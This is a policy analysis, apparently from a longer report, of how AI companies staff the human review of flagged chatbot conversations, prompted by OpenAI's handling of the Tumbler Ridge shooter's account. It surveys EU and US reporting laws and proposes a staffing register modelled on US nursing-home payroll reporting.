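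If the Wall Street Journal's account is even roughly right, a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the decision, since a dozen people discussed the one account. The problem was the threshold, or how somebody applied it. OpenAI could publish all five measures (its reviewers' number, location, training, turnover and workload) without revealing that problem, or whether a reviewer can call the police or only recommend it. In August 2025 OpenAI said its reviewers could ban accounts, but it was vaguer about referrals, writing that "we may refer" a case. It would help to know how many referrals the investigators recommended each year and how many of those the company made.

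The courts may eventually establish what happened. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had no office in Canada at the time of the shooting, which makes this kind of investigation harder, as Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* noted.

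### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company considers the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the software flags a chat. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to include Canadian experts in mental health and law in the office that assesses threats (reported in *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting* (2026)). O'Leary's letter doesn't mention hiring more reviewers or how many OpenAI had.

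O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting, and Global News asked the company for the exact date. If it was October 2025, and staff had then rechecked the accounts they had banned for violence earlier that year, they would presumably have referred Van Rootselaar's to the police about four months before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had rechecked them. Doing so takes reviewers' time, so a team struggling with new flags might well not have tried.

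After the shooting, Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). We don't know how many messages that was, so we can't tell how much work he was asking for.

### How false alarms can overwhelm reviewers

A low false alarm rate can still produce a huge number of false alarms when software screens hundreds of millions of people. That figure is invented.

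Suppose 500 million users start two chats a day each, and the software wrongly flags one harmless chat in 10,000. Nearly all the chats are harmless, so the number of false alarms is about

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 a day

If a reviewer needs five minutes to read each flagged conversation in context, the company needs about 347 reviewers on duty at all times, or roughly 1,460 full-time workers. A team of 50 full-time reviewers would have about 12 on duty at a time and a utilisation of 29, meaning that flagged conversations would arrive 29 times as fast as the team could review them.

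Real threats add little to this workload, but they are hard to find in it. Suppose 100 of the day's chats come from people planning violence, and the software flags 90 of those chats. Only about one flag in 1,100 would then be genuine. A reviewer who reads 96 flagged chats in an eight-hour shift would see a real threat about once every 12 shifts. After two weeks of horror stories, song lyrics and angry jokes, the reviewer could easily mistake it for another false alarm.

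Instead of hiring 1,460 people, the company can make the software stricter about what it flags. Suppose a stricter setting produces only 3,000 flags a day but catches 40 of the 100 real threats instead of 90. The team of 50 can now keep up, with utilisation just under 0.9 and no backlog. But 60 dangerous chats a day never reach a reviewer, and a manager who looked only at the queue would mistake the change for an improvement.

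Checking the flagging thresholds, as O'Leary promised, could make more difference than any change to the review team. But lowering them would help only if there were enough people to read the additional flagged conversations.

Better software can improve both sides of this trade-off. For example, a second model could reread each flagged chat and discard the obvious false alarms before a person sees them. If that cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million without missing many more real threats, about 15 full-time reviewers could handle the 1,000 false alarms a day. A company could truthfully say that trained people review flagged chats whether it needed 15 reviewers or 1,460, and whether or not it had enough of them.

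The same figures show what Solomon's request might involve. At 3,000 flags a day, a company collects about 1.1 million in a year. Rereading them all would take the team of 50 more than ten months, with nobody reviewing new ones in that time. Rechecking only the accounts the company had banned for violence would be much quicker, and would have found Van Rootselaar's.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

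OpenAI announced at the end of October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give figures for any earlier quarter, a breakdown by country, or the number of users or conversations. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest.

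Two hundred referrals a quarter, or a little over two a day, is almost no guide to the reviewers' workload. If OpenAI refers one in every 50 cases that people review, its reviewers handled about 10,000 cases in the quarter, which two full-time people could do at five minutes each. If it refers one in 5,000, they handled a million, which would take about 160 people at the same pace. Serious cases surely take far longer than five minutes, but accounting for that doesn't narrow the range.

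The table compares what OpenAI has said in its letter, its two posts on safety and the October announcement with the five measures.

| Measure | What OpenAI has said | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "A small team" in August 2025 | Headcount, full-time equivalents, number on duty |
| Location | Nothing about reviewers | Countries, languages |
| Training | Reviewers learn its policies and protocols; outside fields advise on hard cases | Length, refresher courses, number of experts |
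| Turnover | Nothing | Leavers, time in the job |
| Workload | Over 200 police referrals in a quarter | Flags, reviews, escalations, handling time, time from flag to decision |

The Pulitzer Center's description of a "tiny group" of reviewers who can't keep up is no more precise about size. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a larger figure, but it covers the people who rate chats to improve OpenAI's models, the programme that Cox uncovered. Those contractors do a different job from the reviewers who decide whether to ban a user or call the police, so they shouldn't count towards the size of the safety team.

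OpenAI almost certainly knows its own workload. Its software creates the flags and so can count them, and the company had a total for referrals within a month of the quarter's end. OpenAI has probably consolidated these figures and withheld them. Whether it knows its reviewers' turnover is less certain, because it refers to them only as "trained personnel" and doesn't say whether a vendor employs any of them. If they are all on its own payroll, it has their start and leaving dates. If not, it may be in the position Meta was in with Sama.

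OpenAI may publish more figures. According to Rijo, it has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't said which data or committed to publishing even the number of accounts it bans. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to this kind of arrangement. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who make money from them.

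### Would publishing the figures do harm?

There are good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. Someone planning an attack could avoid the phrases the software flags if they knew them, but the total number of flags wouldn't help them do that. Staffing by language and hour of the day is more sensitive, since it could show an abuser when nobody is available to read Hungarian, for example. An annual staffing total for each language would reveal much less, and large social media platforms in the EU already publish moderator numbers by language.

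Reviewers also need protection, because they ban people who fantasise about shootings, and some of those people would like to know who banned them. This is a strong reason to withhold names and office addresses, but a headcount doesn't help anyone find a reviewer. If only two or three reviewers work in a country, the company can give a figure for the wider region.

Publishing small numbers could compromise users' privacy. A count of one referral in a small country might identify the person, particularly after a well-publicised arrest, whereas a worldwide total of 200 identifies nobody. Statistical agencies routinely merge or round small counts to avoid this problem, and OpenAI could do the same.

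A commentary in The Tyee (2026) raises a different privacy concern, that vulnerable people may stop confiding in chatbots if they think a company will report them to the police under criteria they can't see. Nobody has studied how large this effect is, but publishing figures could reduce it. In the example with the stricter setting, people read three chats in every million, which many users would probably find reassuring. If the true rate were one in a thousand, some users would stop confiding in ChatGPT, with good reason.

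Commercial secrecy is a weaker argument for AI labs than it was for Waymo, because a competitor would learn little about a language model from the number of chats that people review. Waymo's rivals could use its request rate to judge how good its software is.

Lawsuits may be a bigger deterrent to publishing, though OpenAI hasn't said so. Before the September complaints, Bond counted more than 30 cases against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. A published backlog would be useful to those plaintiffs. They may be able to get the figures through the courts, but a company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise publishing them first.

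OpenAI has chosen to publish only its referral count, which could mislead on its own. After Tumbler Ridge, a rising count makes the company look as if it is taking threats seriously, even if many of the referrals are mistaken. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should press for openness instead of more reports to the police.

A mistaken referral can do serious damage. OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, after OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, and he is barred from approaching his son. (He was therefore detained in June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.) He denies guilt, and his lawyer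 argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. He may well have been dangerous, but a count of referrals includes any mistaken ones, so OpenAI would also need to publish how many the police found to be justified.

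## What current law asks AI developers to report about oversight staff

No law in force requires OpenAI to publish the number of its reviewers, so it could leave that number out when it published its referral count. The European Union came close to requiring it in August 2026, when it placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which makes large social media platforms report their moderator numbers in a staffing table. But the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and search engines don't have to fill in that table.

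### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission announced the designation on 31 August in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to minors and to users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

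Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and very large search engines to report every six months, but only platforms have to include details of their moderators. The European Commission's reporting template therefore marks every row of the staffing table "Only for VLOPs" (very large online platforms), along with the free-text fields on moderators' qualifications, training and support, so search engines leave them all blank.

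Search engines must still describe how they train and assist moderators, but the template has no separate field for this. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 covers it in a paragraph. Reviewers get "extensive training", Microsoft periodically checks their decisions, and its vendors must provide wellness programmes. The paragraph doesn't include the number of reviewers, although Bing has about 172 million monthly users in the EU. Microsoft also argues that Bing does not generally engage in "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users don't supply the content, and OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT's answers.

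Google runs both kinds of service. Its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts the moderators for Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not for Search. Google puts YouTube's moderation workforce at over 8,600 full-time equivalents worldwide. Excluding advertisements, Search received about 4.7 million complaints about moderation in six months, nearly ten times as many as YouTube. Software may handle most of the Search complaints, so they are a poor measure of human workload. Still, the volume of complaints isn't why the law treats the two services differently.

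AI developers were already reporting under the Act's general rules before the designation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, a catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The letter mentions "human oversight" of OpenAI's automated tools but doesn't include the number of people who provide it. The overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions "human trainers" who review Claude's responses, also without a number. Anthropic notes there that the Commission's template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai, a fair point since the Commission designed it around posts and accounts.

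OpenAI might still have to count its reviewers for the staffing table, but only if the Commission designates ChatGPT, or part of it, as a platform. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. The catalogue of custom chatbots looks like the best candidate for platform designation because its users publish things for other users, but it would need 45 million monthly users in the EU.

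The Commission may not need to wait for that. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must cover in its risk assessment. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the public version but would have to send the Commission the full text. The Commission can also demand information from any designated service. It used this power in May 2024 to ask X about its moderation resources after X reported a smaller team. A similar request to OpenAI could cover all five measures, though the public might never see the answers.

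### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight more directly than any of the other laws. Its main oversight provisions apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

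Neither article requires a deployer to count its overseers or report on them. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's logs must identify those two people, and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months. The deployer could use these logs to count its checkers and the matches each one handles, but it doesn't have to send the totals to anyone.

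Article 27 comes closest to requiring a staffing report. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They send a regulator the results, which include a description of how they will carry out human oversight. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the questionnaire, so it could ask for the number of overseers and their expected workload without a change to the law.

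These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

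Even then, Article 26 will cover hardly any moderators, remote assistants, preference raters or reviewers of flagged chats. The list of high-risk uses includes neither content moderation nor ordinary chatbots, and driverless cars come under separate vehicle legislation. Raters mostly work before deployment. The provider of a high-risk system must document its labelling procedures, but not how many people did the labelling.

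Raters may benefit from the Act in another way. Its high-risk list includes software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or monitors their performance, and it covers self-employed people. If the software Outlier uses to track raters falls into that category, Scale AI will need competent people to oversee it.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

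The Code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. They must make sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks have appropriate resources, and the Code lists human resources first among these. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a headcount. The systemic risks it names are biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation, which have little to do with most oversight work. A developer would probably read the clause as covering its evaluation and security teams, but not the people who decide whether to report a violent user to the police.

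The transparency chapter is more relevant to raters because it includes a documentation form on which developers describe how they obtained their training data, including the methods and resources they used to annotate it. A conscientious developer might give the number of raters and the vendors who supplied them, but another could write only "third-party annotation services." The AI Office sees the form only if it requests it, and the public doesn't see it at all. But the major developers have already agreed to complete the form, so the AI Office could learn a good deal by asking each of them what it means by "resources."

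### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of risks from models they use internally.

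None of these documents has to include a number for any of the five measures. The law also leaves out most human review because it focuses on catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge falls well below that threshold. California requires robotaxi companies to keep a list of their certified remote assistants but has no similar rule for the people who review chats at AI labs.

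SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, which could expose staffing problems. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A vendor's contractor who reads flagged chats may know the most about the backlog, but would struggle to qualify either as an employee or as someone who does that kind of work.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Amendments signed in March 2026 bring the act close to SB 53, so it is unlikely to reveal much more about staffing than SB 53 does.

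New York's amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Financial supervisors are used to asking whether a bank has enough compliance staff. The department might later ask the same about an AI developer's safety staff, although it would have to connect the question to the catastrophic risks the law covers.

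### What listed companies tell investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe their "human capital resources" in annual reports since November 2020. The description includes the number of employees and any workforce measures that managers focus on, such as retention. Companies only have to include what is material to understanding the business as a whole.

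The rule doesn't specifically require companies to count contractors. Contract workers outnumber employees at Alphabet, so its employee count covers less than half of the people who work for it. Alphabet is even less likely to report a separate figure for raters, because a few thousand of them are hardly material to the finances of a company that size, even if they matter a lot to its chatbot.

In September 2023 the regulator's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies report turnover and separate counts of full-time, part-time and contingent workers. The regulator has not made this a rule. Such a rule would show investors how many workers of each type a company has, but the single company-wide turnover figure would average software engineers and content moderators together.

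### Raters who work through platforms in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive contains the most useful reporting duty for preference raters, though it was designed mainly with delivery riders and drivers in mind. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals, whether in person or online. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

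Under Article 17, a platform must give national authorities and workers' representatives:

- the number of people working through it, broken down by how active they are and by their contractual status;
- average weekly hours and income for those who work regularly;
- the average duration of their activity;
- the intermediaries it has contracts with.

It must supply these figures for each member state and, unless it is a small company, update them at least every six months.

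Outlier seems to fit the definition. If it does, Scale AI will have to separate active raters from dormant accounts, which would make its figure of more than 900,000 workers much easier to interpret. Weekly hours partly measure workload. The duration of activity could roughly indicate turnover, although a platform might take it to mean the length of a working session rather than the time since someone joined.

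The directive has two big limitations as a source on who trains chatbots. It covers only work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so a rater in Nairobi isn't counted, while a Kenyan who rents an Italian account would probably be counted as Italian. The platform also doesn't have to send its figures to the public or to the AI developers that buy the ratings, so OpenAI could know less about its European raters than an Austrian labour inspector does.

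The directive may not cover vendors that employ raters or moderators on ordinary contracts. National laws will also differ, and some countries may adopt them late.

### Sustainability reports and supply chains

Two other EU laws cover workers outside Europe. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to report on their social and environmental effects, and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large ones to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU delayed parts of both in 2025 and cut their scope sharply in early 2026.

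The reporting directive now applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue, starting with the 2027 financial year. The reporting standards adopted in 2023, which the Commission has since set out to simplify, require a company to report how many employees it has, how many left during the year and its turnover rate. None of the other laws discussed here requires companies to report a turnover rate.

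These figures cover a company's employees worldwide, so they can include moderators in Africa. Teleperformance, the French company that owns Majorel, has to count its staff in Accra. But it has roughly half a million employees, most of them in call centres and similar work. If the 150 moderators in Accra had turnover of 200% a year and everyone else had 60%, the company-wide rate would be about 60.04%, and readers of the report would not notice a problem in Ghana.

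The client's own report would be even less informative. If Meta buys moderation from Teleperformance, the moderators are workers in Meta's value chain, and the standards mostly require descriptions of risks and policies for such workers. American companies with enough business in the EU don't have to report until 2029, on their 2028 financial year.

The due diligence directive could reach a rater in Kenya more directly, because it covers suppliers that help to develop a company's product. After the cuts, it applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue, and to foreign companies that earn that much within the EU. By July 2029, they must identify where serious harm is most likely and act to prevent it. An AI developer that took this duty seriously would want to know how many raters its vendors use and how quickly those raters leave, but the directive doesn't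 require either figure.

The 2026 changes also limit what a company can ask of its suppliers. It should request information from a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it can't reasonably get that information another way. Legislators wanted to spare small suppliers from too many questionnaires. A request for a vendor's staff turnover on one client's project should still pass this test, since usually only the vendor has the records. However, a client that doesn't want this information can now cite the limit as a reason not to ask.

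### Having competent overseers and showing how many there are

For each law, the table separates any duty to have competent overseers from any duty to report how many there are.

| Law | Staff a company must have | Staff numbers it must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | No set standard | None | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | None | December 2027 or August 2028 |
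| Code of Practice | Appropriate human resources for systemic risks | None | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | No set standard | None | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | No set standard | Probably none | January 2027 |
| US securities rule | No set standard | Employees, to the public | November 2020 |
| Platform Work Directive | Sufficient, competent overseers of the platform's automated systems | Platform workers and their hours, to authorities and workers' representatives | December 2026 |
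| Sustainability reporting directive | No set standard | Employees and turnover, to the public | 2027 financial year, under the narrowed scope |
| Due diligence directive | No set standard | None | July 2029 |

The Platform Work Directive is unusual in requiring platforms to have "sufficient" as well as competent people to oversee automated decisions about workers. But the numbers platforms report under Article 17 cover only those workers, so an inspector would have to ask separately for the number of overseers.

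Suppose a company uses AI to screen 4,000 job applications a day and assigns one person to oversee it. She is an experienced recruiter who has taken every available course on the system and has full authority to overrule it, so she formally meets the standard of competence in Article 26. But in an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 7.2 seconds for each application. A regulator could reasonably object that she can't oversee the system effectively, but the company doesn't have to report her workload, so the regulator would probably learn about it only through a complaint or an inspection.

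A duty to publish numbers has the opposite weakness, because a company can comply however few staff it has. The Digital Services Act sets no minimum, so X complied in 2023 by disclosing that it had one Dutch-speaking moderator. The disclosure at least let anyone see the figure and question it. Publishing a headcount of one would reveal less about the problem at the recruiter's company. One overseer might be enough for 20 applications a day, so readers would also need to know about the other 3,980 applications.

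## A staffing report that would close the gaps, with lessons from US nursing homes

American nursing homes already report the kind of information that the recruiter's regulator would need. Every quarter, they tell the federal government how many hours each nurse and aide worked each day, and the government compares those hours with the number of residents. This system, the Payroll-Based Journal, replaced self-reported figures that the government rarely audited. Ten years of use have made it fairly clear which parts would be worth copying for AI oversight workers.

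### The Payroll-Based Journal

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs America's largest public health insurance programmes, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. According to KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*, they could sometimes guess when inspectors were coming and bring in extra staff. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for payroll-based figures instead, and reporting them became compulsory in July 2016, according to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*.

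The procedure in CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) is roughly this:

1. The home gives everyone who provides direct care a unique identifier that contains no personal information. Contract and agency staff get one too.
2. For each day, the home records each person's job and paid working hours. It leaves out meal breaks, leave and training.
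3. It submits the records within 45 days of the end of the quarter. CMS accepts no corrections after that.
4. CMS combines the hours with a daily count of residents, publishes the results and audits some of the homes.

A nursing home remains responsible for its data even if it pays a vendor to submit them. AAPC's *Regulatory Change* quotes a memo under which CMS gives a home one star for staffing, the lowest rating, if its data are missing or badly wrong. Driverless vehicle companies instead have an incentive to withhold staff numbers, since the six that gave Senator Markey none came off better than Waymo, which gave one.

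CMS also determines for itself who has left a home, rather than relying on the home to report it. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services explains that anyone who hasn't worked at a home for 90 consecutive days counts as a leaver. The threshold was 60 days until July 2024, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Updates Total Nurse Staffing Turnover Performance Standards for SNF VBP Program*. CMS lengthened it so that people on short leave would not count as leavers. A similar rule would settle when a preference rater whose project has stopped counts as having left the vendor.

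When a home gives a worker a new identifier, CMS requires it to link the new identifier to the old one. Otherwise the worker appears to have left and the home's reported turnover rises, which gives homes a reason to comply. CMS counts departures from each home rather than from the company that owns it. Under the same rule, a Sama moderator who transferred to data annotation would count as having left Meta's moderation project.

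### What the payroll records showed

KFF Health News found that 7 in 10 homes had lower staffing under the new payroll-based method, with an average fall of 12%. The industry objected that the old and new methods count hours differently, which may explain some of the fall. But Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes staffing rising around inspections and returning to normal afterwards, which a difference in counting can't explain.

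The inspection finding comes from a 2019 study by Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski. They used a year of daily records from 15,399 homes, as McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. For each home, they compared actual staffing with the level CMS expected given how much care its residents needed. In 54% of homes, total staffing reached the expected level less than 20% of the time. In 91% of homes, staffing by registered nurses, the most highly trained group, reached it less than 60% of the time.

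Federal rules required a registered nurse on site for eight hours a day, and 96% of homes nevertheless met this requirement at least 80% of the time. A regulator who checked only this legal minimum would have seen few problems.

Staffing also fell at weekends. Residents almost certainly got 17 fewer minutes of registered nurses' time per day than on weekdays, though the Vanderbilt release seems to give 17 minutes as the weekend total. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) puts the overall average at 0.66 hours, or about 40 minutes, with weekends 38% lower than weekdays. That implies about 44 minutes on a weekday and 27 on a weekend day.

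Averages can hide a lot of daily variation in staffing. KFF Health News described a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, that had four stars for staffing. It had one aide for every eight residents on its best days and one for every 18 on its worst.

The identifiers let researchers measure turnover across the whole industry for the first time. *High Nursing Staff Turnover In Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski, 2021) traced 492 million shifts at 15,645 homes and found that annual turnover averaged 128%, with a median of 94%. Some homes exceeded 300%, which raised the average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Codifying the Nursing Home Industry's Elusive, Alarming Turnover Rates*. Earlier studies, which often relied on voluntary reports from small numbers of homes, had found lower rates. So estimates of moderators' turnover based on vendors' voluntary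 reports could easily be too low.

Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski calculated turnover by weighting each leaver by the hours they worked. Suppose two raters work 40 hours a week and eight work 5 hours, for a total of 120 hours. If the eight part-timers leave, ordinary turnover is 80%, but weighted turnover is only 33%. If the two full-timers leave instead, ordinary turnover is 20% and weighted turnover is 67%. The weighted measure is better for preference rating because a few people often do most of the work.

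Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski suggested that the government publish staff turnover for each nursing home. The government began doing this in January 2022, according to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

### Errors and gaming

Payroll records contain mistakes too. In *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked registered nurses' hours for March 2024 and found unsupported hours in 45 of 100 sampled items. The auditors estimated that 42% of nurses had some unsupported hours, but that these made up only 5% of total hours, or about 18 hours per affected nurse that month. LeadingAge (2026) reports that homes wrongly included meal breaks and training, but also left out paid work. The totals are accurate enough to compare homes, but a regulator would be unwise to build a case on a single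 worker's record.

Homes also respond to whatever CMS rewards. In 2018 CMS began giving a one-star staffing rating to homes that had no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter. Afterwards, 27% fewer homes reported any such days, according to HHS OIG's *Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns*. But 7% more reported days with some nursing time that fell short of the required eight hours. Residents are presumably better off with a nurse for four hours than with none, but bringing one in for part of the day was also the cheapest way for a home to avoid the penalty.

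Payments can have a similar effect. *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Ruffini and colleagues, 2024) studies a reform that tied nursing homes' public funding to their staffing levels. Homes increased their staffing, but mainly by hiring for lower-wage roles. If regulators judged an AI developer by its number of reviewers, it might likewise hire many low-paid beginners, so a staffing report needs to give reviewers' training and experience alongside their number.

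The definition of turnover has caused the most trouble. The average home reported nursing turnover of 53.3% in early 2022, according to HCPLive's *Staff Turnover Rates in Nursing Homes Linked to Lower Quality of Care*. Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski had calculated 128% for earlier years, and much of the gap probably comes from the method. CMS takes the jobs that people held or started in a given period and calculates the share that ended, which can't exceed 100%. A home that replaced all its nurses every quarter would have turnover of 400% under the standard formula and at most 100% under CMS's.

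CMS also ignores anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. The rule is meant to exclude people who only cover an occasional shift, but it also excludes those who quit in their first two weeks. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, recalculated turnover without the rule. They found that the rule excluded 45% of new hires by 2022–2023 and lowered average turnover by about 19 percentage points. When they sorted homes into ten equal groups by turnover, only 30% stayed in the same group under both definitions. Homes that used many contract workers were especially likely to look more stable than they were.

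The 120-hour rule would be even worse for preference raters. Someone who rates answers for nine hours a week would fall just short of the threshold, so they would never count as having joined or left. Petterson and colleagues suggest publishing a second figure that covers everyone, separating contract staff from employees, or weighting leavers by hours, and all three would work for AI developers.

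Petterson and colleagues could find the flaw because CMS publishes individual workers' daily records, labelled with worker identifiers, from spring 2020 onwards. If it had published only the turnover rates, outsiders could not have tested the definition.

### Do outcomes matter more?

David Gifford of the American Health Care Association, the nursing home trade group, told KFF Health News that staffing is important but "what really matters is what the overall outcomes are". An AI developer could similarly argue that the number of reviewers doesn't matter if they catch the dangerous chats.

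Evidence from nursing homes gives some support for using staffing as a measure of quality. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, compared 14,717 homes and controlled for average staffing. Homes where the number of aides and practical nurses often fell well below usual levels had lower quality. *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes*, a study led by Karen Shen, found that an extra 10 percentage points of nursing turnover in the two weeks before an inspection was associated with 0.241 more citations, about 4% of the average.

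These effects are modest and may not be causal. *Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited* (2024) points out that managers choose staffing levels and quality goals together, so a home may have both more nurses and fewer falls because it is well managed. A staffing figure should therefore not be treated as a safety rating.

But Gifford's argument depends on reliable outcome data. Grabowski told McKnight's that homes report most of their own outcome measures, such as pressure ulcer rates, and that CMS rarely audits them, so these measures could be as flattering as the old staffing figures. Outcomes are even harder to measure for AI oversight. A dangerous chat that a reviewer wrongly dismisses looks the same in the records as a harmless one, and any consequences may take months to appear. Waymo's remote assistance probably looked fine on most days before the San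 Francisco blackout. A company can measure outcomes better by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of decisions, and it should publish the results in the same report as the staffing figures.

### The internal register

No regulator has adopted a full scheme of this kind for AI oversight workers. The one proposed here consists of a detailed register inside the company and a shorter report for people outside it. Ideas from existing laws or proposals are cited, and the rest are original inferences from the Payroll-Based Journal and the cases of Meta, Waymo, Scale AI and OpenAI.

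The register has one record for each worker on each project. The table gives an invented entry for a person who reviews flagged chats.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7F3K-2210 | Counts each person once |
| Employer and project | Vendor B, flagged chats | Turnover on this project |
| Role | Reviewer | Separate figures for each job |
| Country of work | Portugal, last checked in May | Location |
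| Languages | Portuguese, English | Cover for each language |
| Certifications | Violence, self-harm | Who can take which cases |
| First and last day worked | 3 March, still active | Tenure and turnover |
| Shift | 14:00 to 22:00, with 0.5 hours of breaks and 1 hour of training | Staff on duty, training |
| Items handled | 66 in 5.5 hours | Handling time |
| Decisions rechecked | 4, of which 1 overturned | Error rate |

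The identifier and the equal treatment of contract staff come from the Payroll-Based Journal. The list of certifications resembles the one California requires for remote assistants.

Shift times are an addition to what CMS requires. CMS collects only daily totals, so its data can't show whether a home had almost no staff at 3 a.m. This gap matters more for remote assistance and chat review, where a backlog can build up within an hour.

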